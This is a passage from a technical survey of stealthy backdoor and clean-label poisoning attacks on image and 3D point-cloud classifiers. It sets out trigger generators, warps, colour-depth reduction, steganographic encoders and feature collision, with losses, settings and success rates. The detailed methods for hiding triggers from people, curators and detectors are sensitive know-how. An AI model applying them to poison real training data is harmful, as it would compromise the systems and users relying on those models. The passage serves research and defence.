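where L is the usual classification loss, yᵢ the true label and t the target label. The weights a and b balance accuracy on clean images against success on triggered ones. T must itself be the generator that minimises Σ L(f(T(xᵢ)), t) for that classifier, within the limit ε. The generator thus learns residuals to which the classifier already responds, while the classifier learns to respond more strongly to the residuals it gets. Doan and colleagues found that the balance between a and b affected which goal the classifier reached first, but not its final performance.

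When both networks train at once, each change to the generator alters the triggered images, and adjusting to them can worsen the classifier's performance on clean ones. The backdoor part of the loss may also fall to zero early, after which the classifier improves only slowly on clean images. Doan and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, the classifier trains on triggered images from a fixed copy of the generator while a second copy learns from the changing classifier. After a while, the second copy replaces the fixed one, and the cycle repeats. In the second stage, they freeze the generator and tune only the classifier, on both clean and triggered images. They added this stage because the first alone gave good accuracy on the simple digits of MNIST but not on the other datasets.

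The experiments set ε to 0.005 and used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet. With a single target label, the attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets, and accuracy on clean images was close to that of an ordinary model. In a harder version, where the target for each class is the next class in the list, the success rate was 99% on MNIST, 94% on CIFAR-10, 100% on GTSRB and 59% on TinyImageNet. The model has to recognise an image's class to output the next one, and it classified only 58% of clean TinyImageNet images correctly, which would explain the lower rate on that dataset.

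According to Doan and colleagues, the residuals are between 1/1000 and 1/200 of the input. With an ε of 0.005 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, every image has a PSNR of at least 46 dB, well above the averages in the FFCBA table. Doan and colleagues report that people typically see no difference below an ε of 0.01, even on greyscale digits. Varying ε from 0.001 to 0.1 made no significant difference to the attack's performance, so a more visible trigger offered the attacker little benefit in this setting.

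However, the setting favours the attacker, who controls the whole training process and trains the classifier on clean and triggered versions of the same images. The guarantee also covers only the ℓ∞ distance, which treats plain and textured areas alike.

### Only one kind of change

An attack can also use a type of change that people are bad at noticing. Wang, Zhai and Ma argue for this in *BppAttack* because measures such as the ℓp norms and SSIM do not match human vision. The difference between the poisoned and clean images can then be quite large.

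In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bend the image slightly. Their trigger is a warping field M, which maps each pixel of the new image to the position in the original that supplies its colour. To make the field, they place a coarse grid of k × k control points over the image and give each point a random displacement. They rescale the displacements to an average size s along each axis, then interpolate smoothly between the points to get a displacement for every pixel. If a displacement lands between pixels, the colour is a weighted mix of the four nearest ones. Displacements that would reach outside the image stop at its edge to avoid leaving a suspicious blank border.

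A warp adds no foreign content to an image. Nguyen and Tran argue that people easily spot such content but are bad at recognising small geometric changes. The smoothness of the field also helps, because neighbouring pixels move together and lines bend gently without breaking. The residual at each pixel is roughly the displacement times the slope of the brightness there, so it is close to zero on a plain wall, where people would notice noise most easily, and large along edges. If a sharp boundary between black and white moves by half a pixel, the values beside it can change by half the full scale, a hundred times LIRA's limit. Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75, and used k = 4 and s = 0.5. The warp shows mainly on shapes that viewers know to be regular. The images that people caught most often included a round traffic sign that was no longer quite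 round and one with a slightly curved edge.

When k or s was too small, attack success dropped because the model treated the warped images like ordinary ones with wrong labels. The ASR at the chosen settings was 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on GTSRB. However, models trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn small pixel-level artefacts of the processing instead of the warp. Nguyen and Tran therefore added correctly labelled images with random jitter on top of the warp, so that artefacts alone no longer predicted the target label. The CIFAR-10 model trained this way classified 93.6% of the jittered images correctly, compared with 94.2% of clean ones, so it did not respond to just any distortion.

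BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. Ordinary images store each red, green or blue value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. With d bits there are only 2ᵈ levels, and the attack moves each value to the nearest one:

T(x) = round( x · (2ᵈ − 1) / 255 ) · 255 / (2ᵈ − 1).

Wang and colleagues normally use five bits, or 32 levels. These levels are 8.2 units apart, so rounding moves a value by at most 4.1. They cite research showing that people are insensitive to such small changes in colour depth. Rounding can still be visible on smooth surfaces. A patch of sky that brightens gradually from 100 to 116 would turn into three flat bands with edges between them.

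Wang and colleagues use Floyd–Steinberg dithering to hide the bands. The method goes through the image pixel by pixel and passes each rounding error to neighbours it has not yet processed. If it rounds one pixel up, it becomes more likely to round the next ones down. An area whose original brightness lies halfway between two levels becomes a fine mixture of both, which the eye blends into roughly the original shade. Single pixels may be further from their original values than with plain rounding, but the average over a small area stays close.

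The attack success rate was at least 99.8% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the face dataset CelebA. Wang and colleagues had to change the training to get this result, because ordinary training struggles with such a slight trigger and can teach the model an imprecise version of it. They added counterexamples, which were images with other faint perturbations computed to push the model towards the target label, so that the model had to respond specifically to the reduced colour levels. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked well with up to six bits, but success fell at seven, where plain rounding changes each value by at most about one level.

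Color Backdoor adds the same three numbers to every pixel, one for each component of a colour space. The colour space can be RGB or, as in the main experiments of Jiang and colleagues, LUV, which separates lightness from colour. They base the attack on shape bias, the human tendency to sort objects by shape more than by colour. Edges and textures stay in place, so the result can pass for the same scene in different light, and a reviewer without the original has little reason to object. The residual can still be large. For instance, adding 20 levels to every value lowers PSNR to about 22 dB, but the picture may just look slightly brighter.

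A shift that is too large looks unnatural, and the model has trouble learning one that is too small. Jiang and colleagues search for a shift that balances the two with particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidate shifts and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far. To rate a candidate, they briefly train a stand-in model on images poisoned with it and check how quickly the model learns the trigger. They add the penalties for missed PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS thresholds to this rating. The attacker only needs to be able to supply poisoned images, and needs no access to the victim's model or training.

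*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, presents DUBA, an attack that changes only chosen frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. A wavelet transform separates an image into a coarse version and several layers of detail. DUBA takes detail from a second picture, of a dog's ear, and mixes it into two middle layers of the clean image, leaving the broad shading and the finest detail unchanged. The image's existing edges and textures help hide the additions. Blend can leave a recognisable second picture over the first, but DUBA does not.

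The next steps are meant to hide the change from software that examines frequencies, too. A Fourier transform describes an image by how strong each frequency is (the amplitude) and how the waves line up (the phase). Gao and colleagues combine the altered image's phase with the clean image's amplitude, so an inspection of amplitudes should find little. They then mix the result with the clean image using a cosine transform, giving the altered image a weight of λ. They apply this transform twice because, as they point out, mixing after a single transform is the same as mixing the pixels directly. The second transform doesn't change that, because the transform is linear. The two rounds of mixing shrink the residual to λ² of its size, or 49% at their setting of 0.7, which makes the trigger fainter but does not move it to other frequencies. When they set λ to 0.3, which leaves 9% of the residual,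 the ASR fell from nearly 100% to 70%.

Finally, DUBA removes the trigger wherever the clean image is nearly black or nearly white, since added detail would show there. Gao and colleagues train on a weaker trigger than they use in the attack, as Chen and colleagues did with Blend. On 100 classes of ImageNet, they measured a PSNR of 36.2 dB for DUBA, 29.7 dB for WaNet and 20.6 dB for Blend. The visible BadNets patch scored 35.1 dB and had a slightly better SSIM than DUBA, so these scores are weak evidence that DUBA is hard to see.

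The attacks differ in what they limit and also in what the attacker has to control.

| Attack | Limit on the change | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Xue and colleagues | Penalty on the norm of one fixed pattern | Retraining of the model |
| FFCBA | PSNR penalty and ℓ∞ limit | Training data; FSBA also requires knowledge of the victim's model |
| LIRA | ℓ∞ limit | Training |
| WaNet | One smooth warp | Training |
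| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels, with dithering | Training |
| Color Backdoor | One colour shift, with limits on average scores | Training data |
| DUBA | Detail at chosen frequencies | Training data |

A penalty lets training make larger changes where they help the attack most, but a few images may end up conspicuous. A limit prevents this, though only as far as the chosen score can measure it. A fixed transformation may look natural even when it scores poorly, but the attacker cannot freely reshape it to suit the classifier. That may be why WaNet and BppAttack both needed special training before the model learned the intended trigger.

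### Changes that survive rounding

Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but a generator produces fractions. If it raises a value from 120 to 120.3, saving the image rounds the value back to 120 and erases that part of the trigger. An attacker who feeds numbers straight into a model can avoid this rounding, but one who publishes poisoned images has to save them first, which rounds the values.

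Rounding matters most for the faintest triggers. On a scale of 0 to 1, one stored level is about 0.0039, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. LIRA's limit of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels, so after rounding, each value is unchanged or differs by one level. At the smallest limit that Doan and colleagues tried, 0.001, no value could change by more than about a quarter of a level, so the saved image would be identical to the original. Their training procedure has no rounding step, so the 100% success rate does not show that the trigger would survive in a file. Rounding affects warps and colour shifts much less, because many of their changes are several levels or more.

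In a second attack, Li, Xue and colleagues avoided fractions by writing the trigger into the image's bits. They converted the word "Apple", repeated 100 times, into 4,000 binary digits and used these to replace the lowest bit of each colour value, which changes the value by at most one. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the remaining digits went into the second-lowest bits, and some values changed by up to three levels. About half of the replaced bits would already have matched by chance. Shorter texts changed the image less but were harder for the model to learn. It needed 300 passes through the training data with 200 characters, and 11 with 600.

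That method spreads its changes without regard to what the classifier finds easy to recognise. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, train a generator to choose the places, but allow only changes of −1, 0 or +1. For each colour value, the generator outputs two probabilities, p₋ for lowering it by one level and p₊ for raising it by one. Neither can exceed 0.5. The attack then draws a random number n between 0 and 1 and applies this rule:

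- if n < p₋, lower the value by one
- if n > 1 − p₊, raise the value by one
- otherwise, leave it alone

The changes are whole numbers from the start, so rounding does not remove them. However, the rule that turns probabilities into these changes makes the generator hard to train. A slight increase in a probability usually leaves the outcome the same and occasionally flips it, so there is no slope to use for adjusting the generator. Zhong and colleagues therefore first train a small network to imitate the rule with a smooth curve, then keep that network fixed while they train the generator through it, together with the classifier.

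Zhong and colleagues' loss also includes a penalty, with weight β, on the number of changed values. On 128 × 128 images, their attack changed 0.73% of the values on GTSRB and 2.13% on CelebA, or roughly 360 and 1,050 of the 49,152 values in each image. The corresponding PSNRs are about 69 and 65 dB. By comparison, an attack that uses a network to hide a message in each image changed 91% of the values on GTSRB, and 39% of them by five levels or more. With a single target label, Zhong and colleagues report an ASR of 99.9% on GTSRB and almost 100% on CelebA, while accuracy on clean images fell by about half a percentage point. BppAttack became less successful when its changes shrank to about one level, so the size of the change alone does not determine whether a model can learn it. Zhong and colleagues' generator had the advantage of learning where to put each change, though the two attacks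 also differ in their training and datasets.

The penalty had a narrow useful range. With β at zero, the generator changed nearly half of all values. Those changes would still give a PSNR of about 51 dB, but a program that looks for unusual frequencies detected the altered images more than 90% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues started training with β above 0.2, the classifier did not learn the trigger.

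## How do encoder-decoder networks write a trigger into an image?

LIRA and the attack by Zhong and colleagues train the trigger generator together with the classifier it will fool. An attacker who can only supply data can't do that, but can instead train the generator with a network that learns to extract a hidden message from the altered image. If that network can learn to extract the message, a classifier can probably learn to recognise the trigger. The design comes from image steganography, which hides messages in pictures.

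### One loss for the picture, one for the message

The first network, the encoder, receives a clean image x and a message m, usually a string of bits, and outputs a near-copy x′. The second, the decoder, receives only x′ and outputs its best guess at the message, m′. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

λ_I · D(x, x′) + λ_M · E(m, m′).

D is the image reconstruction loss, and E is the message-recovery loss, which grows with the errors in m′. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018), an early system of this kind, used mean squared error for both. Its encoder receives a copy of the whole message at every position in the image, so it can write any bit anywhere.

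The two losses conflict. An encoder that returns x unchanged minimizes the picture loss, but the decoder can then only guess, and gets about half the bits right. Printing the bits across the picture in black and white would make them easy to read but ruin the picture. As with a penalty on visible change, training reaches a compromise between these extremes.

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) built *StegaStamp* to hide web links in printed photographs. They found that they had to set the weights on the losses that penalize image changes to zero until the decoder was accurate, and then raise them. With the full penalty from the start, the encoder would probably have learned to leave images unchanged before the decoder had learned to read anything. They also trained separate models for messages of different lengths, each tuned to recover at least 95% of the bits.

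| Message length | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 29.9 dB | 0.100 |
| 100 bits | 28.5 dB | 0.101 |
| 150 bits | 26.5 dB | 0.128 |
| 200 bits | 21.8 dB | 0.184 |

The mean squared error rises more than sixfold as the message grows from 50 to 200 bits. The encoder also has to change the image more if the message must survive damage to the image. When Zhu and colleagues trained HiDDeN to withstand JPEG compression, the PSNR of the brightness channel fell from 44.6 to 30.1 dB.

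### ISSBA: a hidden string as the trigger

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, turned StegaStamp's design into a backdoor attack, now usually called ISSBA. The attacker chooses a string, such as the name or number of the target label, and trains an encoder and a decoder on clean images. The loss has four parts:

- the ℓ2 size of the residual, with weight 2.0
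- LPIPS, with weight 1.5
- a critic, which is a network that judges whether an image contains a message, with weight 0.5
- the errors in the recovered string, with weight 1.5

After this training, the attacker no longer needs the decoder. The encoder writes the string into the poisoned images, which the attacker gives the target label, and later into the images used to activate the backdoor.

The encoder computes the residual from both the image and the string, so each image gets a different one. Training with the picture losses helps fit the residual to the particular image, which isn't possible with a fixed pattern. Even so, Tancik and colleagues report that StegaStamp's residual is often very subtle in fine texture but sometimes visible in large smooth areas.

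Li, Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if no two images have the same trigger. This is a weak condition, since residuals can differ between images and still have a large part in common. In a more informative experiment, they computed the residual for one test image and added it to another. The attack success rate dropped from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet photographs, but only from 100% to 98.1% on the face photographs of MS-Celeb-1M, so the residuals for faces were almost interchangeable. They suggest that this is because faces resemble one another. Even the 23.3% suggests that the ImageNet residuals have something in common, because a clean model almost never gave these images the target label.

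The classifier learns to associate the traces the encoder leaves in an image with the target label. It never receives the string as text and never uses the decoder. Its response hardly depends on what the picture shows. When Li, Li and colleagues ran images of pure random noise through the encoder, the ASR was at least 99.9%. But every poisoned image carries the same string, so the classifier might be responding to that string or to any output of this encoder. Encoding test images with a different string would help to distinguish the two. In either case, the string's meaning is irrelevant. *GhostEncoder* (2023) uses the same kind of trigger against networks that train without labels, and its string can also be anything.

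The main experiment used 200 ImageNet classes, 224 × 224 pixel images and a 10% poisoning rate. For comparison, Li, Li and colleagues also tested BadNets and Blend. Both used a 20 × 20 pixel white square with a cross in it as the trigger, at full strength for BadNets and at 10% strength for Blend.

| Attack | Benign accuracy | ASR | PSNR | Largest change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
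| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 25.6 dB | 236 |
| Blend | 85.1% | 95.8% | 45.8 dB | 23 |
| ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 27.2 dB | 83 |

On the face data, ISSBA had an ASR of 100% and a PSNR of 28.7 dB. The ASR stayed above 95% on both datasets with only 2% of the images poisoned.

The attack is strong, but its image scores are poor for a trigger its designers call invisible. A PSNR of 27.2 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels per pixel value. Li, Li and colleagues say their images still look natural, whereas the Blend square is quite obvious on dark backgrounds despite its much better scores. Their claim is plausible because PSNR doesn't depend on where in the image the changes are, but it rests on their own impression.

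Some of ISSBA's visible change may be unnecessary. Tancik and colleagues built StegaStamp to carry 100 bits through printing and photography, while a classifier with one target label only has to detect whether the mark is there. But a fainter encoder does not always work. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three ready-made encoders on a model that edits pictures from written instructions. The backdoored model was meant to return a preset picture whenever its input had been encoded.

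| Encoder | PSNR | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| VINE | 37.9 dB | 55% |
| StegaStamp | 31.9 dB | 96% |
| RoSteALS | 28.4 dB | 89% |

VINE changed the images least and was the least successful, but StegaStamp was more successful than RoSteALS while changing them less. Chen, Huang and colleagues attribute this to StegaStamp having altered the editing model's internal representation of the images the most. Three encoders are too few to establish a general rule.

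### M-to-N: a hidden picture as the trigger

Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, hide a picture instead of a string. Their attack has N target labels and M triggers for each, any one of which can activate the backdoor. Each trigger is an ordinary photograph from the target class, converted to greyscale. On ten ImageNet classes with four targets, the ASR was 94.2% with greyscale pictures but only 52.7% with colour ones.

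An embedding network receives the clean image x and the trigger picture k and outputs the altered image x′. A recovery network R then tries to reproduce k from x′. Three losses govern this part of the design:

visual consistency = ‖x′ − x‖²

feature = ‖V(x′) − V(k)‖² / n

recovery = ‖R(x′) − k‖² + ‖R(x) − blank‖²

V gives the features that a pretrained VGG network extracts, and n is the number of features. The first two losses conflict because one keeps the pixels close to the clean image while the other pulls the features towards a picture of something else. The second half of the recovery loss requires R to output a blank image when it receives a clean one. Without this half, and with only one trigger picture, R could output that picture for every input, and the recovery loss would be zero even if the embedding network had written nothing.

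Hou and colleagues present the recovered pictures, which look like the originals, as evidence that the altered images contain the triggers. This evidence is weaker than it seems because R trains on the same M × N pictures that the attacker will use, so it could memorise them. With four triggers, the altered image would then need only two bits to indicate which one R should output. Hiding so little information would help explain the high PSNR (44.9 dB on CIFAR-10 with four target labels).

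Tests that remove parts of the design show how much the attack depends on message recovery. They use CIFAR-10 with four targets and one trigger per target.

| Networks used | PSNR | ASR | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 49.3 dB | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Embedding and recovery | 43.5 dB | 99.4% | 93.9% |
| Embedding, recovery and discriminator | 44.8 dB | 99.7% | 94.4% |

The embedding network alone produced the images closest to the clean ones, but the attack failed. Benign accuracy was also five points lower, probably because the classifier was learning from wrong labels with no usable trigger to link them to. Adding the recovery network reduced similarity to the clean images by 5.8 dB and made the attack succeed almost every time.

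### What a discriminator adds

A pixel loss penalises a faint regular grid no more than irregular changes of the same size, although the grid is much easier to notice. A discriminator can penalise the grid. It is a network that receives one image at a time, without the original, and estimates the probability D that the image is clean. That puts it in much the same position as a dataset curator. The usual objective is

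log D(x) + log(1 − D(x′)).

The discriminator learns to raise this value by scoring clean images high and altered ones low. The encoder learns to lower it by producing images that the discriminator scores as clean. As the discriminator discovers a telltale pattern, the encoder has to stop using it. (The algorithm that Hou and colleagues print has both networks lower the same expression, which would make them cooperate. This is probably a sign error, since the text describes them as opponents.)

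Zhu and colleagues saw artefacts in HiDDeN's encoded image when they trained it with the pixel loss alone, but none when they added a discriminator. The discriminator's benefit in M-to-N is less certain. It raised PSNR by 1.3 dB in a single comparison, which could be chance, because PSNR also varied between 41.3 and 45.9 dB, with no consistent trend, across versions of the attack with different numbers of targets.

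Fooling the discriminator shows only that one network, at the end of its training, could not tell the images apart. A detector trained later may do better. When Zhu and colleagues gave a separate detection program access to their finished encoder, it classified 98% of the images correctly. When the program had access only to other encoders trained the same way, it did no better than chance. If an attacker uses a public encoder, defenders may be able to obtain it too.

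A discriminator also can't guarantee that people will miss the change, because networks and people are sensitive to different things. It can't replace the pixel loss either, because it never compares x′ with x and so doesn't penalize the encoder for turning one realistic photograph into another.

### Reconstruction errors as the trigger

An attacker can even make a trigger without encoding a message, by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The rebuilt image always differs slightly from the original, and these errors have a distinctive pattern that can serve as the trigger.

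*MirrorAttack* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) uses an autoencoder to poison 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. Each object has 1,024 points, or 3,072 coordinates, which the autoencoder compresses to a code of 512 numbers. It then rebuilds the object by using the code to fold a flat grid of 32 × 32 points into shape in two steps. The attacker trains the autoencoder on the clean dataset, passes a few objects through it and gives the results the target label.

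The training loss combines two distances between the original and the rebuilt object, neither of which involves the backdoor. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points would have to move to turn one cloud into the other, so it also increases when points bunch up in the wrong places.

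Poisoning 2% of the objects in ModelNet40 gave an ASR between 98.8% and 99.8% on four of the five classifiers, but only 82.0% on PointNet, an older network that is less sensitive to fine local geometry. The rebuilt objects had less than half the Chamfer distance of those made by IRBA, an earlier attack that bends shapes locally, but a larger distance than objects rotated by 10 degrees.

In ISSBA and M-to-N, the recovery loss keeps the mark readable. MirrorAttack has no such loss, so training steadily weakens the trigger, and a perfect autoencoder would return the original object with no trigger. Bian and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between reconstruction error and attack success. The kind of error also matters. On ModelNet10, training without the Chamfer distance produced visibly poor shapes and raised the ASR on PointNet from 81.3% to 98.0%. Training without the Wasserstein distance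 also made the shapes worse, as measured by Wasserstein distance, but lowered the ASR to 72.6%.

The autoencoder fixes the strength of the trigger, so Bian and colleagues added a way to dilute it. With images, an attacker could multiply the residual by a number t between 0 and 1. Point clouds have no residual to multiply, because the points in the rebuilt object do not correspond one to one with those in the original. Bian and colleagues therefore describe both surfaces as sums of smooth waves over a sphere and mix the two sets of wave strengths. At t = 0.4, the ASR was still almost 100% on two of the three classifiers tested.

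Some errors are conspicuous even though the average distances are small. Bian and colleagues concede that the autoencoder loses detail in thin parts such as the legs of chairs and tables. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) criticises the attack as harder to conceal on more complex objects.

*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to images, but lets the attacker choose what kind of error remains. The attacker first makes an obvious change, such as colouring all the edges in a photograph dark red. An autoencoder trained to undo that change then restores the picture, and the faint traces it fails to remove become the trigger. Because the traces follow the edges, they differ from image to image. The attack success rate reached 99.8%, and poisoning 1% of the training images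 was enough to implant the backdoor. The same autoencoder also worked on a different dataset without retraining, so an attacker would need to train it only once.

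## How are poisoned images kept close to the original when their labels must be right?

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. A visual-similarity constraint hides the alteration and keeps the label correct, since a picture of a bird that changes too much may stop looking like a bird.

### Why the model can ignore the trigger

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much harder the attack becomes when the labels are right. They poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The attack success rate of BadNets fell from 88.1% with wrong labels to 2.6% with correct ones, and that of Blend fell from 78.0% to 1.4%.

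The gap arises because a model learns most from images it gets wrong, and a correctly labelled bird is easy to classify without the trigger. Poisoning more images helps only at an extreme rate. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target class, both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, but accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to about 85%, a drop that anyone comparing accuracy by class could notice. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the model misclassified all clean images from that class because it had learned to rely on the trigger alone.

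*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three ways around the problem: a specially designed strong trigger, a method called feature collision, and suppression of the features that identify the class. Turner and colleagues chose suppression. Before adding the trigger to an image x with label y, they replaced x with

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

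where L is the classification loss of a separate model they had already trained. The new image is as hard as possible for that model to classify while staying within ε of the original. They set ε to 300 in the ℓ2 norm, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, because every image they inspected at that setting still fitted its label. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this is a change of about 5.4 levels per value, or a PSNR of 33.5 dB. With only 75 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten possible target classes, while the plain patch had no effect with fewer than 300. The model also had a high loss on the poisoned images when Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from them, which confirms that it was using the trigger to classify them.

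A larger ε made the attack stronger and the labels less plausible. When Turner and colleagues added random noise instead, a little helped the attack, but a lot made it fail. They suggest that a model trained on very noisy images learns to use the trigger only when the image offers no other evidence. At test time, the trigger appears on clear photographs, which offer plenty.

An attacker can also poison images that are already hard to classify. While training a model on clean data, Wu and colleagues counted how often its prediction for each image changed from right to wrong. They favoured images for which this happened often and which the model confused with many different classes. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, choosing these images raised the ASR of clean-label BadNets from 37.2% to 82.1%, and that of clean-label Blend from 53.4% to as much as 84.9%. The triggers were no stronger, so the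 gain required no extra change to any image.

### Feature collision

The second approach makes a poisoned image resemble one picture to a person and a different one to the model. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start with a base image b from the class whose label they want the model to return, and a target image v from another class. They compute the poisoned image as

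p = argmin_x ‖φ(x) − φ(v)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²,

where φ(x) stands for the features of x in the network's next-to-last layer.

The first term pulls the features of the poisoned image towards those of v. The second keeps its pixels close to those of b, so that an honest annotator gives it the label of b. The weight β works like λ in the penalties on visible change. At β = 0, v itself would be a perfect solution, but the attack would fail because an annotator would label v correctly.

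In training, the model learns to label the poisoned image as b, although the image's features match those of v. If the features stay fixed, the model must move its decision boundary to do this, and v is likely to end up on b's side with the poisoned image. The attack has no trigger, so the attacker later submits v unaltered and gets the wrong label, but only for v.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a trained network and retrains only its last layer for a new task. The task was to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. A single poisoned image made the model misclassify v in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The success rate was also 100% when they replaced the β term with a strict limit on the change to each pixel value of two levels out of 255, which guarantees a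 PSNR of at least 42 dB.

This setting was unusually easy to attack. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images, so it could accommodate almost any single example. When they retrained every layer of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image was not enough. The early layers adjusted until the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class, while the features of v stayed where they were.

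To prevent this separation, they used 50 poisoned images made from different base images, and first blended v into each base at up to 30% opacity. About 60% of the attacks then succeeded in a test with birds and dogs. The blended image replaces b in the formula, so the β term measures only later changes and not the blending itself, which can change a pixel value by up to 76 levels. Shafahi and colleagues say the overlay is not noticeable for some target images, but Chen and colleagues found a cartoon at 20% opacity clearly visible.

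The attacker also needs to know φ. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable when the attacker has the victim's own network, but two images that coincide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a variant that tolerates more error, in which several poisoned images surround v in feature space. The model is likely to give the whole region between them the same label.

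### Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor by replacing the single picture v with pictures that contain a trigger. The trigger is a small patch of random colours. Let s be an image from a source class, T(s) the same image with the patch on it, and b an image from the target class. The poisoned image z minimises

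‖φ(z) − φ(T(s))‖², subject to ‖z − b‖∞ < ε.

To a person, z looks like an ordinary member of the target class, and it has the right label, but its features resemble those of a source image with the patch. The attacker reveals the patch only at test time, so a curator who inspects every training image cannot find it.

One such image would teach the model about only one source picture with the patch in one place. To make the attack work on new pictures, Saha and colleagues optimise many poisoned images together. At each step, they paste the patch at random positions on fresh source images and pair each patched image with the poisoned image whose features are closest. They then adjust the poisoned images to bring the features in each pair closer together.

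The experiments used ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones of the target class. The victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet to distinguish the two classes. Without poisoning, the model correctly classified 98.7% of the patched source images. The table shows this rate after poisoning at three pixel limits, and the minimum PSNR each limit guarantees.

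| Pixel limit ε (of 255) | Guaranteed PSNR | Patched source images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 46.0% |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 43.7% |
| 32 | 18.0 dB | 42.2% |

Quadrupling the permitted change raised attack success, measured as the share of patched images misclassified, by less than four percentage points. The results had standard deviations of 15 to 18 points, so even that difference may be chance. Patch size had a much larger effect. Accuracy on the patched images was 63.0% with a patch 15 pixels wide and 11.8% with one 60 pixels wide, partly because a large patch can cover the object. The limit ε applies only to the training images, so it does not affect the strength of the patch at test time. A limit of eight levels was apparently enough to bring the features close together. Saha and colleagues tried nothing lower, so it is unknown how small the limit can be before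 the collision fails.

In the same test, ordinary BadNets, which uses a visible patch and wrong labels, did about as well. With 100 poisoned images, 42.4% of patched images were still classified correctly. But the method depends on features that hardly change during training. When the attack used features from an earlier layer and the victim retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. In a 20-class version, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of images from one chosen source class, but on only 30.7% when they could come from any other class. When Zeng and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch with 25 poisoned images, the attack's success rate was 4.9%.

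### Triggers that resemble the class

The attacks so far use an arbitrary trigger and alter the rest of the image until the model learns it. Zeng and colleagues instead designed the trigger to match the target class. Their attack, Narcissus, adds one pattern δ to every poisoned image:

δ = argmin Σ L(f_s(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The sum covers images x from the target class t, and f_s is a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. Turner and colleagues changed each image to raise the loss on its correct label, whereas Narcissus adds a pattern that lowers it. The surrogate then assigns a higher probability to "bird" when a picture of a bird carries the pattern. The pattern acts as a concentrated feature of the class, so the victim's model tends to learn it along with the natural features and later responds to it in pictures of other things.

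This also reduces what the attacker has to know. Turner's method and feature collision need images from other classes, whereas Narcissus needs only images of the target class and unrelated public images. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on TinyImageNet, which shares no classes with it, and then briefly on the target class.

With ε at 16/255, Narcissus had an ASR of 97.4% on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 25 images. It reached 99.9% on PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 3 of 12,454 images poisoned, and 85.8% on TinyImageNet with 50 of 100,000. No other clean-label attack in the comparison exceeded 6% on any of the three datasets. With ε lowered to 2/255, Narcissus still had an ASR of about 31% on CIFAR-10.

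Narcissus did much worse in later tests. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 10/255 and measured an ASR of 0.5% for Narcissus, or 1.0% when they made the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time. Zeng and colleagues had used a higher limit, slightly more images, a different target class and a trigger three times as strong at test time. Any of these differences may explain the drop from 97% to 1%, so the attack's ASR is hard to interpret without the settings used.

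Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, combined both ideas in one trigger generator. Like FFCBA, another clean-label attack, it produces a different residual for each image. Its loss is

α·L_t + β·L_nt + γ·L_LPIPS, with every residual limited to ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L_t applies to images of the target class, which the attacker will poison. It pushes a clean classifier's prediction towards the least likely class for the image, which suppresses the natural features. L_nt applies to all other images, which the attacker will use at test time, and pushes the prediction towards the target label. The third term is the LPIPS distance between each altered image and its original. Luo and colleagues gave it ten times the weight of the other two.

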